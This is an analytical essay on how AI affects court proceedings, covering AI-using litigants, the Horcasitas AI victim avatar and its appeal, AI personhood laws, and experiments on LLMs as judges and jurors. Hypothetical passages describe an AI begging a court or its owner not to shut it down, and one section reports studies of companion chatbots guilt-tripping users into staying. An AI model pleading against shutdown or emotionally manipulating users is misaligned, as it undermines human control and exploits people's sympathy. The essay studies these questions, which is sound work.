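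There is little evidence that AI is reaching the neediest people. Courts waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36% as the number of these plaintiffs grew. Complaints flagged as using AI were about as likely as others to come with a waiver. But 79% of them came from people who had not appeared before in his sample, compared with 70% of other complaints, so AI seems to be bringing in new litigants, not just helping habitual ones sue more.

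Judges already read filings from people without lawyers generously and forgive technical errors. A Connecticut judge remarked that AI might therefore give such litigants an "unfair advantage", according to Law360's *Pro Se Party Given 'Benefit Of The Doubt' After Conn. AI Filing*. This concern is reasonable when AI improves the drafting, since there is then less reason for leniency about form. It is much less persuasive about the substance of a case, because a chatbot can invent a precedent or encourage a hopeless claim, and its user often can't tell. One defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help, and had her whole case thrown out. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

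Rosenstengel's ban on using AI in the courtroom is harder to defend on grounds of equality. A lawyer still has training, notes and perhaps a colleague at the table, while a self-represented litigant who loses the phone may have nothing. A lawyer prompted the ban, and it probably does prevent some bad answers, but it mostly burdens people who have no other help.

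## Assessing an AI that speaks as a witness or victim

An AI avatar can speak as the victim, even a dead one, rather than on the victim's behalf as an advocate would. The leading example is *State v. Horcasitas*, in which a synthetic version of a man killed in a road-rage shooting addressed his killer in a video played in court. The judge praised the video and imposed a long sentence, which an appeal court later overturned.

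### The Pelkey video

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. Pelkey was unarmed, but he had left his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's vehicle. A jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

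Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, gathered 48 statements from people who had known him but got stuck on her own. She had not forgiven Horcasitas and did not want to pretend she had, although she felt sure that her brother would have forgiven him. Kim (2025) recounts in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* that Wales decided to write a script from her brother's perspective. She wrote every word of it, and her husband and a business partner spent a few days turning it into a video, using several AI tools to create Pelkey's face and voice. They worked from a photograph from the funeral and about four and a half minutes of footage. They trimmed his beard, removed the sunglasses from his hat and added a laugh.

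At the sentencing on 1 May 2025, Wales played the nearly four-minute video after nine relatives and friends had spoken. The avatar began by saying that it was an AI recreation. It told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness and "in God who forgives". It did not ask for a particular sentence.

Judge Todd Lang told the family that he "loved that AI" and thought it was genuine. He noted that they had demanded the maximum sentence but he had not heard Pelkey ask for it. He then gave Horcasitas 10.5 years for manslaughter, the maximum available because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors.

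This was more than the State had requested for the killing. Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026), which quotes the appeal court's opinion at length, reports that prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7. Early reports differed on the State's request, with 9 years in PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) and 9.5 in Simple Justice's *Using AI, Judge Considers Dead Victim Impact (Update)* (2025).

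Lang gave Horcasitas a longer sentence for the killing than the State requested, but the total appears to have been shorter than the State wanted. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment because one of his shots had hit another vehicle. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, reports that the State wanted him to serve the two sentences one after the other, whereas Lang let them run at the same time. If prosecutors had the same endangerment sentence in mind, they were asking for more than 11 years in all, and Lang imposed 10.5.

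### Why the appeal court vacated the sentence

On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and sent the case back for a new sentence. No Arizona court had previously ruled on an AI depiction of a victim. The judges objected mainly that the video presented the sister's invented statements as the victim's own. It showed "the victim and his thoughts created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", and so erased what they called the "interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought.

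The State had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, she honestly believed he would have said these things, and they were consistent with something he had written, which another brother read out in court. These are decent reasons to think that Wales knew Pelkey well, and they would support letting her describe his beliefs. But her guess about how he would have reacted to his own killing is still not his testimony.

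The panel compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 decision about the murder of a police officer. The photographs showed the officer's children at his graveside, and the Arizona Supreme Court had considered them close to the limit of what was acceptable. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes the panel's opinion: "The AI video crossed that line." Unlike the photographs, the avatar's speech did not record a real moment. The panel did not object to the video's genuine footage of Pelkey, because that footage recorded real moments.

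The court therefore objected less to emotion than some of the coverage suggests. Gault's headline attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but it comes from Horcasitas's argument. Children at a grave are probably harder to watch than a man in a baseball cap who says he is going fishing. Under the panel's reasoning, a harrowing home movie could be acceptable, but an avatar with an invented script could not, even if it were dull.

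The avatar opened with a disclaimer, but it also called itself "a true representation" of Pelkey, and the panel concluded that "No disclaimer could cure that error." Lang's remarks only partly support this view. He told the family that they had let Chris speak from his heart "as you saw it", so he evidently knew he was hearing their opinion. But he also spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas", as though Pelkey himself had forgiven him.

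Lang understood the avatar to be forgiving the man, but the script did not say that. Wales told Martinson that she had deliberately made the avatar say only that her brother believed in forgiveness in general, because only he could have chosen to forgive this man. This is the best evidence for the panel's worry that viewers forget who is talking, though a judge might have made the same mistake if Wales had read the lines herself.

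Horcasitas's appeal was also harder because Jason Lamm, who represented him at sentencing, had not objected to the video. Appeal courts are reluctant to hear complaints that nobody raised when the trial judge could still have dealt with them. The panel therefore reviewed the case only for fundamental error, a demanding standard, and found that the video had made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair". Lamm had no warning about the video, and he told Martinson that he had seen no legal basis for objecting to it because Arizona gives victims so much freedom. At the same hearing he did object to a statement by Wales's husband, who he said had dodged attempts to call him as a witness.

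Because Lamm did not object, the record was also less complete. If he had objected, Lang might have explained how much weight he gave the video, and the appeal court would have had less to guess about.

### What the case can prove about influence

The panel admitted that the record did not show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but found "no question it played a role" and vacated the sentence on that basis. This finding doesn't establish how many years the avatar added, or whether it added any.

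Lamm thinks the video affected the sentence. He told Martinson that Lang had found three mitigating factors, including remorse and a clean record, and could not lawfully find any aggravating ones. A sentence at the very top of the range looks odd on those facts, and Lamm infers that the video cancelled out the mitigation. A warm, funny, forgiving victim may well make a killing seem worse, even if he never asks for a prison sentence.

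But Lang had many other reasons to be severe. He had heard from nine other speakers, received nearly 50 written statements and listened to a family demand the maximum. The 10.5 years was also the presumptive term, which Arizona law treats as the normal sentence for the offence. A judge unimpressed by the mitigation would have imposed it without any video.

The avatar could even have made Lang more lenient. He noticed that it had not asked for the maximum, and he made the two sentences concurrent against the State's wishes. Perhaps he would have made them consecutive if the last statement he heard had been angry. Research on victim impact statements does not resolve this question, since Kahhale and colleagues found no reliable average effect on sentences.

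Lang's praise is weak evidence too. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, although the excerpts in the opinion contain several references to it. Either way, a judge who thanks a bereaved family for a video may only be showing kindness. The experiments on judges also give reason to doubt that judges know what influences their decisions.

The resentencing cannot reliably show how much the avatar added to the original sentence. Wales told Gault that she was prepared to read the avatar's script aloud herself, before the same judge. But Lang has already seen the video, and he knows that a higher court has criticised him for relying on it. If he now imposed eight years, the two-and-a-half-year reduction could not safely be attributed to the avatar's absence. He could cut the sentence to show that he accepts the criticism, or repeat it to show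 that the video never mattered.

An experiment would do much better. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video conveyed an authenticity that a relative reading the same words would not have, as The Akron Legal News reports. This was an argument rather than a finding, but researchers could test it by giving judges the same case file and one of three statements:

1. The avatar delivers the script.
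2. The sister reads the same script aloud, still in the first person as her brother.
3. The sister says in her own words that her brother believed in forgiveness.

Any difference between the first two would come from the synthetic face and voice, while any difference between the last two would come from attributing to a dead man words he did not say. If the second difference were larger, having Wales read the script herself would remove little of the problem.

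Such a study could be moderate in size. Suppose judges' sentences on the same facts typically vary by about a year around the average (a standard deviation of one year). About 63 judges per version would then give an 80% chance of detecting a six-month difference in the average sentence between versions. A study of yes-or-no rulings would need several times as many judges, because each ruling provides less information than a sentence length.

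### The case for allowing avatars

Paul Cassell, a former federal judge and advocate for victims' rights, defended the video within days of the hearing. In *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, Cassell (2025) argued that courts should generally allow such statements, subject to reasonable limits set by the trial judge. Every American state lets victims address the sentencer, and relatives already speak for victims who have died. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed victim impact evidence even in death penalty cases, and Justice O'Connor wrote that it could offer "a quick glimpse of the life" that the defendant had ended. Cassell sees an avatar as a modest extension of the photographs and videos courts have long accepted. The California Supreme Court, for example, allowed an eight-minute home movie of a murdered boy's family trip to Disneyland.

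Cassell accepts that videos can go too far. In *United States v. Sampson* (2004), a federal judge excluded a 27-minute montage of more than 200 photographs set to music. But the montage and the home movie both consisted of real images, so neither is a good precedent for a speech that nobody gave. His point about relatives is stronger, because the law gives them the role of speaking for the dead. The Arizona ruling leaves that role intact and rejects only statements in which relatives speak as if they were the dead person.

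On appeal, the State and the family similarly argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from others shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Jessica Gattuso, the family's lawyer, had earlier compared it to a slideshow. She and Renée Williams, who runs the National Center for Victims of Crime, also pointed out that defendants can answer with their own statements. Horcasitas spoke, as did three people on his behalf, and six others wrote letters.

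But none of them could answer the avatar's claims about what Pelkey thought. It told the court that it showed who he really was, "not how the courtroom portrayed" him, which comes close to contradicting the evidence at trial. Lamm complained to Fox 10 Phoenix that the gentle figure on the screen was nothing like the man witnesses had described, who got out of his car waving his arms and challenged Horcasitas to a fight (Fox 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*). Both portraits may be accurate, since a gentle man can lose his temper. But the defence could not question the avatar as it could those witnesses.

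Williams also argues that impact statements are more about healing than about influencing the sentence. The video does seem to have helped Wales, who found making it cathartic, and her teenage son, who thanked her for letting him hear from his uncle one last time. But a family could get most of this benefit by playing the video after sentencing. Wales also wanted to affect the outcome. She said her goal was to humanise her brother and "to make a judge feel" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

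She fairly objects that the alternative gives a family only a couple of hours to convey 37 years of life to a stranger, and she told Gault that victims' relatives should have every opportunity to do so. She compares AI video to photography, which American courts took about 15 years and several landmark cases to accept. The comparison works for the technology but not for the script. Courts came to trust photographs more as they learned how cameras worked, but a more lifelike avatar would only make it easier to forget that somebody made up the words.

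The ruling does not obviously settle intermediate cases. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, told Martinson that an avatar could have read out something Pelkey wrote about forgiveness while he was alive. The words would then be his own, but this would not answer the objection of Melanie Foote, a Kentucky public defence official, that the software may add a tone or facial expression the person never had. Foote also worries about consent, which a murder victim can hardly give. The case for an avatar seems strongest when a living victim has written and approved the statement but cannot bear to deliver it in person.

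A relative's good faith is a weak safeguard, because a court cannot easily tell a scrupulous relative from a vengeful one. Wales seems to have been scrupulous, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Kim that sincere attempts to represent a dead victim are probably the least objectionable use of AI to create false videos. But Sellitti fears that an avatar asking for a tough sentence might get it. The Arizona rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the avatar asks for.

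### An audience of one judge

Some early commentators were relaxed about the video because no jury saw it. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in litigation at the University of Waterloo, told Kim that its impact was "more limited" for this reason and because the family had not submitted it as evidence. The law firm PilieroMazza also thought a judge was somewhat less likely than a jury to give a manufactured statement too much weight.

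The stakes were limited because the jury had already found the defendant guilty and, without aggravating factors, the sentence for manslaughter had to fall between 7 and 10.5 years. The avatar could have added at most three and a half years to the sentence, though that is still a long time in prison.

Faith in judges is harder to justify. In experiments by Wistrich and colleagues, sympathy influenced judges even on questions where it should have been irrelevant, and sentencing allows far more scope for it.

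Lang also had no chance to screen the video. Gattuso saw it the day before, but Arizona does not require victims to disclose their statements in advance, and prosecutors said they had not known what the family would present. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, told Martinson that he would have wanted to see it beforehand and give the defence a chance to object. Screening would have offered limited protection unless a different judge did it, because the judge choosing the sentence would still have seen the video.

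### Why an AI cannot be an ordinary witness

This happened at a sentencing, where the rules are unusually loose. Under Arizona's victims' rights statute, victims do not speak as witnesses and the defence may not cross-examine them, though it may dispute what they say. An avatar offered as a witness at trial would face three further obstacles.

The first is the oath. American courts require witnesses to swear or affirm that their testimony will be true, and those who lie can go to prison for perjury. An AI can produce the words of an oath, but a court cannot imprison it or otherwise hold it to the promise. A court could punish the person who wrote the script or ran the software, but then that person should testify instead.

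A witness also needs personal knowledge. Wales could have sworn to what her brother told her about forgiveness, but not to what he thought of the man who killed him, because he never had a chance to tell her. Sellitti likewise argues that the relaxed rules at sentencing do not allow one person to report another's thoughts without having heard them. She adds that violence can overturn lifelong beliefs, and mentions people who gave up their support for the death penalty after losing a relative to murder.

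Cross-examining an AI avatar of a witness also cannot establish what the witness saw. In the hypothetical case of Marta, the delivery driver, suppose the cyclist dies before trial. His family trains an interactive avatar on ten years of his messages, and it tells the jury that the light was red. Marta's lawyer asks whether the sun was in his eyes, and the avatar answers calmly that he could see perfectly well. The system has no memory of the junction and has generated an answer that sounds like him. Further questions would reveal more about the software and his writing style, but not whether the light was red.

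If the cyclist told a police officer before he died that the light was red, that would be a real statement, and its use at trial would depend on hearsay law, which restricts out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. In a criminal case, the Constitution also generally bars a statement made to police for use in a prosecution if the defendant never had a chance to question the speaker. Both rules would still apply if an avatar repeated the statement. The avatar would add no probative value, but it would create a large risk of unfair prejudice by making jurors feel as if they had heard from the dead man.

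Hearsay law is harder to apply when a machine produces the content itself. The federal rules define a statement as something that a person asserts, so a scripted avatar's words count as the scriptwriter's, but an answer that the software generates may not be anybody's statement. To have that answer admitted, the party offering it would still have to show that the system produces accurate results, and no testing could show that its account of what a dead cyclist saw is accurate.

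### Avatars and chatbots behind real testimony

AI is more likely to reach a trial by altering or assisting the testimony of real people. PilieroMazza expects lawyers to offer AI-generated videos of depositions, which are sworn pretrial interviews. These would be a better use of AI than the Pelkey video because the witness actually said the words under oath, and the other side usually had a chance to ask questions.

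The synthetic face and voice in such a video would still be a problem, because jurors may consider a witness's manner when they decide whom to believe. The software might give a hesitant witness a steady gaze or add a catch in the voice at the saddest line, and jurors would then be using a designer's choices as evidence of honesty. Playing an ordinary recording of the deposition or having someone read the transcript aloud avoids this.

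Experts who rely on chatbots raise the opposite problem, because the witness is real but may not know where the opinion came from. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculation. On the stand, he could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer. The judge tried a similar calculation on three court computers and got three slightly different results. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration about deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, because it cited two articles that did not exist. Hancock had used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to help draft the declaration.

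Both experts lost credibility, and neither case depended on sympathy. In both, a person had sworn to the content and could be held accountable for it, which was not true of the Pelkey avatar.

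## Assessing an AI that is itself the party

An AI could also be a party to a case, and people might sympathize with it, for example if it begged a court to stop its owner from switching it off. No legal system appears to let an AI bring such a case in its own name. But companies already have to defend their AI products in court, and jurors may have feelings about those products too.

### Who stands in court now

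AI systems are not legal persons under current American law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), so they have no rights or duties of their own. Someone harmed by an AI has to sue a person or a company, such as the developer or the business that used it. Even Stephen Thaler, who spent years asking patent offices to recognise his AI system as an inventor, went to court in his own name.

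In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

Some American states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person. AI Frontiers counts four, but only two of these laws are clearly outright bans. Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects. North Dakota's legislators began with a ban but replaced it with a general definition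 of "person" (Liebman 2026). Tennessee's law of April 2026 excludes AI and software from the definition of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*).

Legislators have introduced bills of this kind in 12 states since 2022. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Kentucky legislator plans a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

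AI Frontiers observes that these laws change little for now and mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. They do guard against one kind of distortion, since a Utah judge moved by a chatbot's plea could not make it a party. But they do not address sympathy in a lawsuit against the chatbot's maker. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* doubts that declaring AI a non-person will change how children experience talking to it. Such a declaration probably won't change jurors' experience either.

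### Delaware's AI companies

The closest thing to an AI party is a type of company that Delaware is considering. A draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let an AI agent manage a single-owner company that could sue and be sued in its own name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the company could do so "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the owner may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. Both authors are promoting the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership behind it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

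Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about it (TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026)).

Parts of the draft would leave less room for sympathy. Courts would presume that the AI intended whatever it did and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Without evidence to rebut that presumption, a lawyer could gain little by portraying the AI as well-meaning. Disputes over the test companies' transactions would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has no juries. The experiments on judges suggest that the absence of juries is only a partial safeguard.

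The owner would generally not have to pay for harm the company caused if the company had enough capital at the time. Exceptions include fraud and letting the company operate outside its stated purpose. Claudio Zucca warns, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that owners could split their activity among many thinly funded AI entities. Many of these could run on the same model, whose developer, under current rules, bears only a small fraction of the harm from its defects. An injured person could therefore win against the AI company and still have to pursue its owner or the developer for the money.

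Under the draft, a machine's plea might also affect a court's decision. The Court of Chancery could dissolve a company for having too little capital or breaking the law, and the owner would probably then shut down the agent. Suppose the agent had written in its records that it was afraid of being shut down. That message would have no bearing on whether the company had enough capital, but the judge could choose a remedy other than dissolution, and sympathy might influence that choice.

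### Sympathy for machines in distress

In the laboratory, some people respond to a robot's plea not to be switched off. Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, had 85 people do tasks with a small humanoid robot and then gave them the choice of switching it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of those 43 left it on. Everyone switched it off when it made no objection.

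The margin of error is wide, and the share of people who would spare the robot could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. Some of those who left it on were afraid of doing something wrong rather than moved by pity. They also had nothing to lose by leaving it on, whereas a judge who spares an AI company may leave its creditors unpaid.

An older experiment suggests that sympathy for a robot gives way easily under pressure. In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. The robot begged to stop as the supposed electric shocks got stronger. Many of the 20 participants seemed to feel sorry for it, but all continued to the maximum voltage when the experimenter urged them to. In Milgram's version with a human victim in the same room, 40% did. A courtroom resembles the robot experiment in one respect, because a judge or an opposing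 lawyer can remind jurors of their duty. Neither experiment involved a legal decision.

### Blame for the same act

A party also benefits if people blame it less, and studies comparing blame for humans and machines have mixed results. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, largely because they thought an algorithm had no prejudiced motive. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable.

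Some of that leniency could be lawful. Certain discrimination claims require proof of intent, and an algorithm's lack of motive may be relevant to them. Others depend only on whether a practice harms one group without adequate justification, and a juror who is more lenient toward the company in such a case distorts the result.

In other situations, people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle and colleagues (2015) asked 316 people about a runaway train that would kill several miners unless someone diverted it towards a single miner. Participants blamed a robot more than a human for failing to divert the train. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) compared reactions to humans and machines in more than 80 scenarios. People tended to judge machines more harshly for physical harm, such as accidents, and humans more harshly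 for unfairness. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that we judge people more by their intentions and machines more by results.

If so, the maker of a self-driving car may face a less forgiving jury than a human driver would, while the maker of hiring software may face a more forgiving one.

People may even want to punish a machine that they think has no mind. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2021) reports this finding from two studies with more than 3,000 participants. Participants doubted that punishing an AI would deter anyone or give it what it deserved, and were unwilling to let it own assets, which it would need to pay a fine. In practice, a jury that wants to punish an AI can act on that wish only by making a company pay.

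Human-like features can reduce how much people blame a machine. In *The mind in the machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator and had another driver cause an accident that was almost impossible to avoid. Participants were in an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car called Iris that spoke in a woman's voice. They blamed the self-driving car less when it had the name and voice, though still more than the ordinary car. Because the other driver was at fault, the experiment shows only that these features can reduce undeserved blame, not that they would reduce blame for a crash the car had caused.

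### A likeable product on trial

In a hypothetical case, a self-driving van that chats to customers in a warm voice hits a cyclist, who sues its maker over faulty brakes. The maker's lawyers play recordings of the van talking to lonely customers. The recordings have no bearing on the brakes, but they may make jurors reluctant to find against the company.

MacCoun's model of the standard of proof gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the jurors fear that a verdict against the maker would take the van off the road, and so see a wrongful verdict against the maker as one and a half times as bad as a wrongful verdict in its favor. The threshold for finding the maker liable then rises from 50% to 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60%, and a cyclist whose claim is 55% likely to be true loses.

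This is an inference, since none of the experiments above tested whether a product's likeability affects verdicts on its maker. The numbers in the example are invented. A study could test this by giving mock jurors the same crash data and engineering reports and changing only the van's voice.

In many cases a product's charm will probably hurt its maker in court. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and draw children in. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The ruling concerned only whether the claims were legally sufficient, so it does not show how a jury would have reacted. But in a case like this, a recording of the chatbot being affectionate would be evidence for the plaintiff, and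 jurors could properly consider its warmth in deciding whether the product was dangerous.

Research on companion apps also suggests that emotional displays can backfire. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 3,300 American adults in which a chatbot tried to stop people from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. These messages increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but they also made people think the company was at greater risk of legal liability, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that had its product beg for mercy in court could easily provoke the same reaction.

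Legislators can limit the effect of sympathy on verdicts by changing what a plaintiff has to prove. A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Jurors who liked the chatbot could then no longer excuse the company by deciding it had been careful, but they could still doubt that the chatbot caused the injury, or award less money. The bill was in committee in mid-November 2026.

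### If an AI can be harmed

Whether sympathy for an AI is misplaced depends partly on whether the AI can suffer. Anthropic calls the moral status of its Claude models "deeply uncertain", as The Regulatory Review notes. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warned that systems that merely seem conscious will lead people to campaign for AI rights. An AI's display of fear misleads the people it moves if Suleyman is right, though some of their sympathy is for a real harm if he is wrong.

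A court could learn little about this from the display itself. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a system can suffer. Because it learned from human writing, it might produce the same plea 80% of the time whether or not it feels anything. After reading the plea, her estimate should be

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.10,

exactly what it was before. She would need other evidence, perhaps about how the system works, and experts disagree about what would count.

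It may also be unclear who would be harmed. Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the right kind of consciousness for personhood. They want the law to protect a unified subject that endures over time, whereas today's systems are more like swarms. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model and a court orders it to delete one, it is hard to say whether anyone has died. This is a good reason to be cautious about personhood, but it doesn't show that the copies cannot suffer.

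The law can take something's suffering into account without making it a legal person. Animals are not legal persons in American courts, but a judge sentencing someone for cruelty to a dog may consider how the dog suffered. Legislators could pass a similar law for AI if the evidence justified it. Until they do, pity for an AI company's software remains an extralegal factor.

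## Assessing AI that helps the decision-maker

Surveys suggest that most U.S. federal judges, like litigants, use AI in some capacity, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Lawfare describes the judges' options as unsatisfactory: they can avoid the best models, use personal accounts on consumer terms, or rely on whatever their legal-research platform includes.

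A judge could also use AI to guard against sympathy. She would give a model the case file and reconsider her decision if its answer differed from hers. This works only if sympathetic presentation affects the model less than it affects her, and if she takes the model's advice even when it goes against a party she likes.

### The war-crimes appeal

In January 2025, Posner and Saran reported that a sympathetic defendant who had apparently swayed real judges did not sway OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had the model decide the war-crimes appeal 25 times in each of four versions, which paired a remorseful or an unrepentant general with a precedent for or against conviction. Their regression results imply that GPT-4o upheld the remorseful general's conviction about 90% of the time and the unrepentant general's about 84%. This small difference could be due to chance, and it is the opposite of the pattern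 among the judges, who upheld the remorseful general's conviction less often.

In Posner and Saran's study, GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported conviction, but still upheld about 76% when the precedent favoured acquittal. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it follows legal rules and ignores everything else, which slightly overstates how closely it followed precedent. They suspect it is biased towards upholding convictions, since appeal courts usually uphold them.

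They also tried to make the model behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, it mentioned the general's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. How sympathetic the defendant was still made no significant difference, but the effect of precedent disappeared, so the instruction made the model less faithful to the law without making it more responsive to sympathy. Asking it to predict the votes of 25 judges didn't help either. It predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth.

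GPT-4o's answers did differ significantly between the two defendants when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. They describe this as more like the judges' behaviour, but they also write that the model agreed more often with the sympathetic man's conviction, which is the reverse of what the judges did. The model's written reasons never mentioned sympathy, so a judge can't tell from a model's explanation whether it ignored the defendant's character.

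### Results for other models

Posner and Saran repeated the appeal with newer models. In a follow-up study, they gave GPT-5 and seven other models the car-accident case in which judges had to decide which state's law applied. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Decision-maker | Effect of a sympathetic defendant in the war-crimes appeal | Followed the law in the car-accident case |
|---|---|---|
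| GPT-5 | Not tested | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None at one setting, reversed at another | 92% |
| GPT-4o | None | 90% |
| o4-mini | None | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not tested | 75% |
| Human judges | More lenient | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | More lenient | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | More lenient at one of two settings | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | Not tested |

The two models that favoured the sympathetic general were also the worst at applying the law to the car accident. Perhaps a model that applies legal rules well is less likely to rely on the defendant's character, though too few models were tested to establish this. A court can't assume that every model's decisions are unaffected by sympathy. GPT-4.1's result also changed with its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

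Posner and Saran suggest that some newer models responded to sympathy because they could read the whole file, whereas GPT-4o worked from summaries that may have left out the sympathetic details. This explanation doesn't fit their own description of the experiment, in which those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs. GPT-4o received both in full, and the summaries covered the trial judgment and the precedent.

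The car-accident results are impressive as a test of legal reasoning but are weaker evidence about the effect of sympathy. No model favoured the more appealing party, but the human judges had shown no clear preference either, so the case doesn't test whether models resist something that sways people. GPT-5's perfect score also comes from running eight versions of one dispute 25 times each, which is much less informative than 200 different cases.

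The score also depends on what counts as the right answer. The experiment treated South Dakota's standard as requiring the law of the state where both people lived, but Posner and Saran doubt that the standard is so rigid. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there, which may have been a reasonable use of discretion rather than a mistake.

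### Models as jurors and sentencers

Other researchers have found biases in models that decide facts or choose amounts. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) collected 2,304 responses from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a sexual-assault case that earlier researchers had given to human mock jurors. Like the humans, the models judged white defendants more harshly than Black ones, and rated guilt as more likely when there were five allegations instead of one. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported the assault sooner, but the timing made little difference to the humans.

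Only the effect of race is clearly a distortion. A delay may affect how well a witness remembers, and several accusers can support one another's accounts, although the law often restricts such evidence. The results don't measure the effect of sympathy directly, but they show that an AI juror can respond to a feature of the defendant that it should ignore.

The AI models also convicted much less often than the humans, in 21% of verdicts compared with 49%, even though their average estimate of the probability of guilt was higher, at 64% compared with 59%. In terms of MacCoun's model of the standard of proof, they seem to have used a higher threshold. A judge who treated such an AI model as a neutral check on sympathy would also import its stricter standard of proof.

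*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because somebody has wronged them. The models rated a student's moral character before and after a classmate broke her iPad. Their ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people in earlier research. This is the closest of Liu's tests to sympathy, but it measured judgments of character rather than sentencing decisions.

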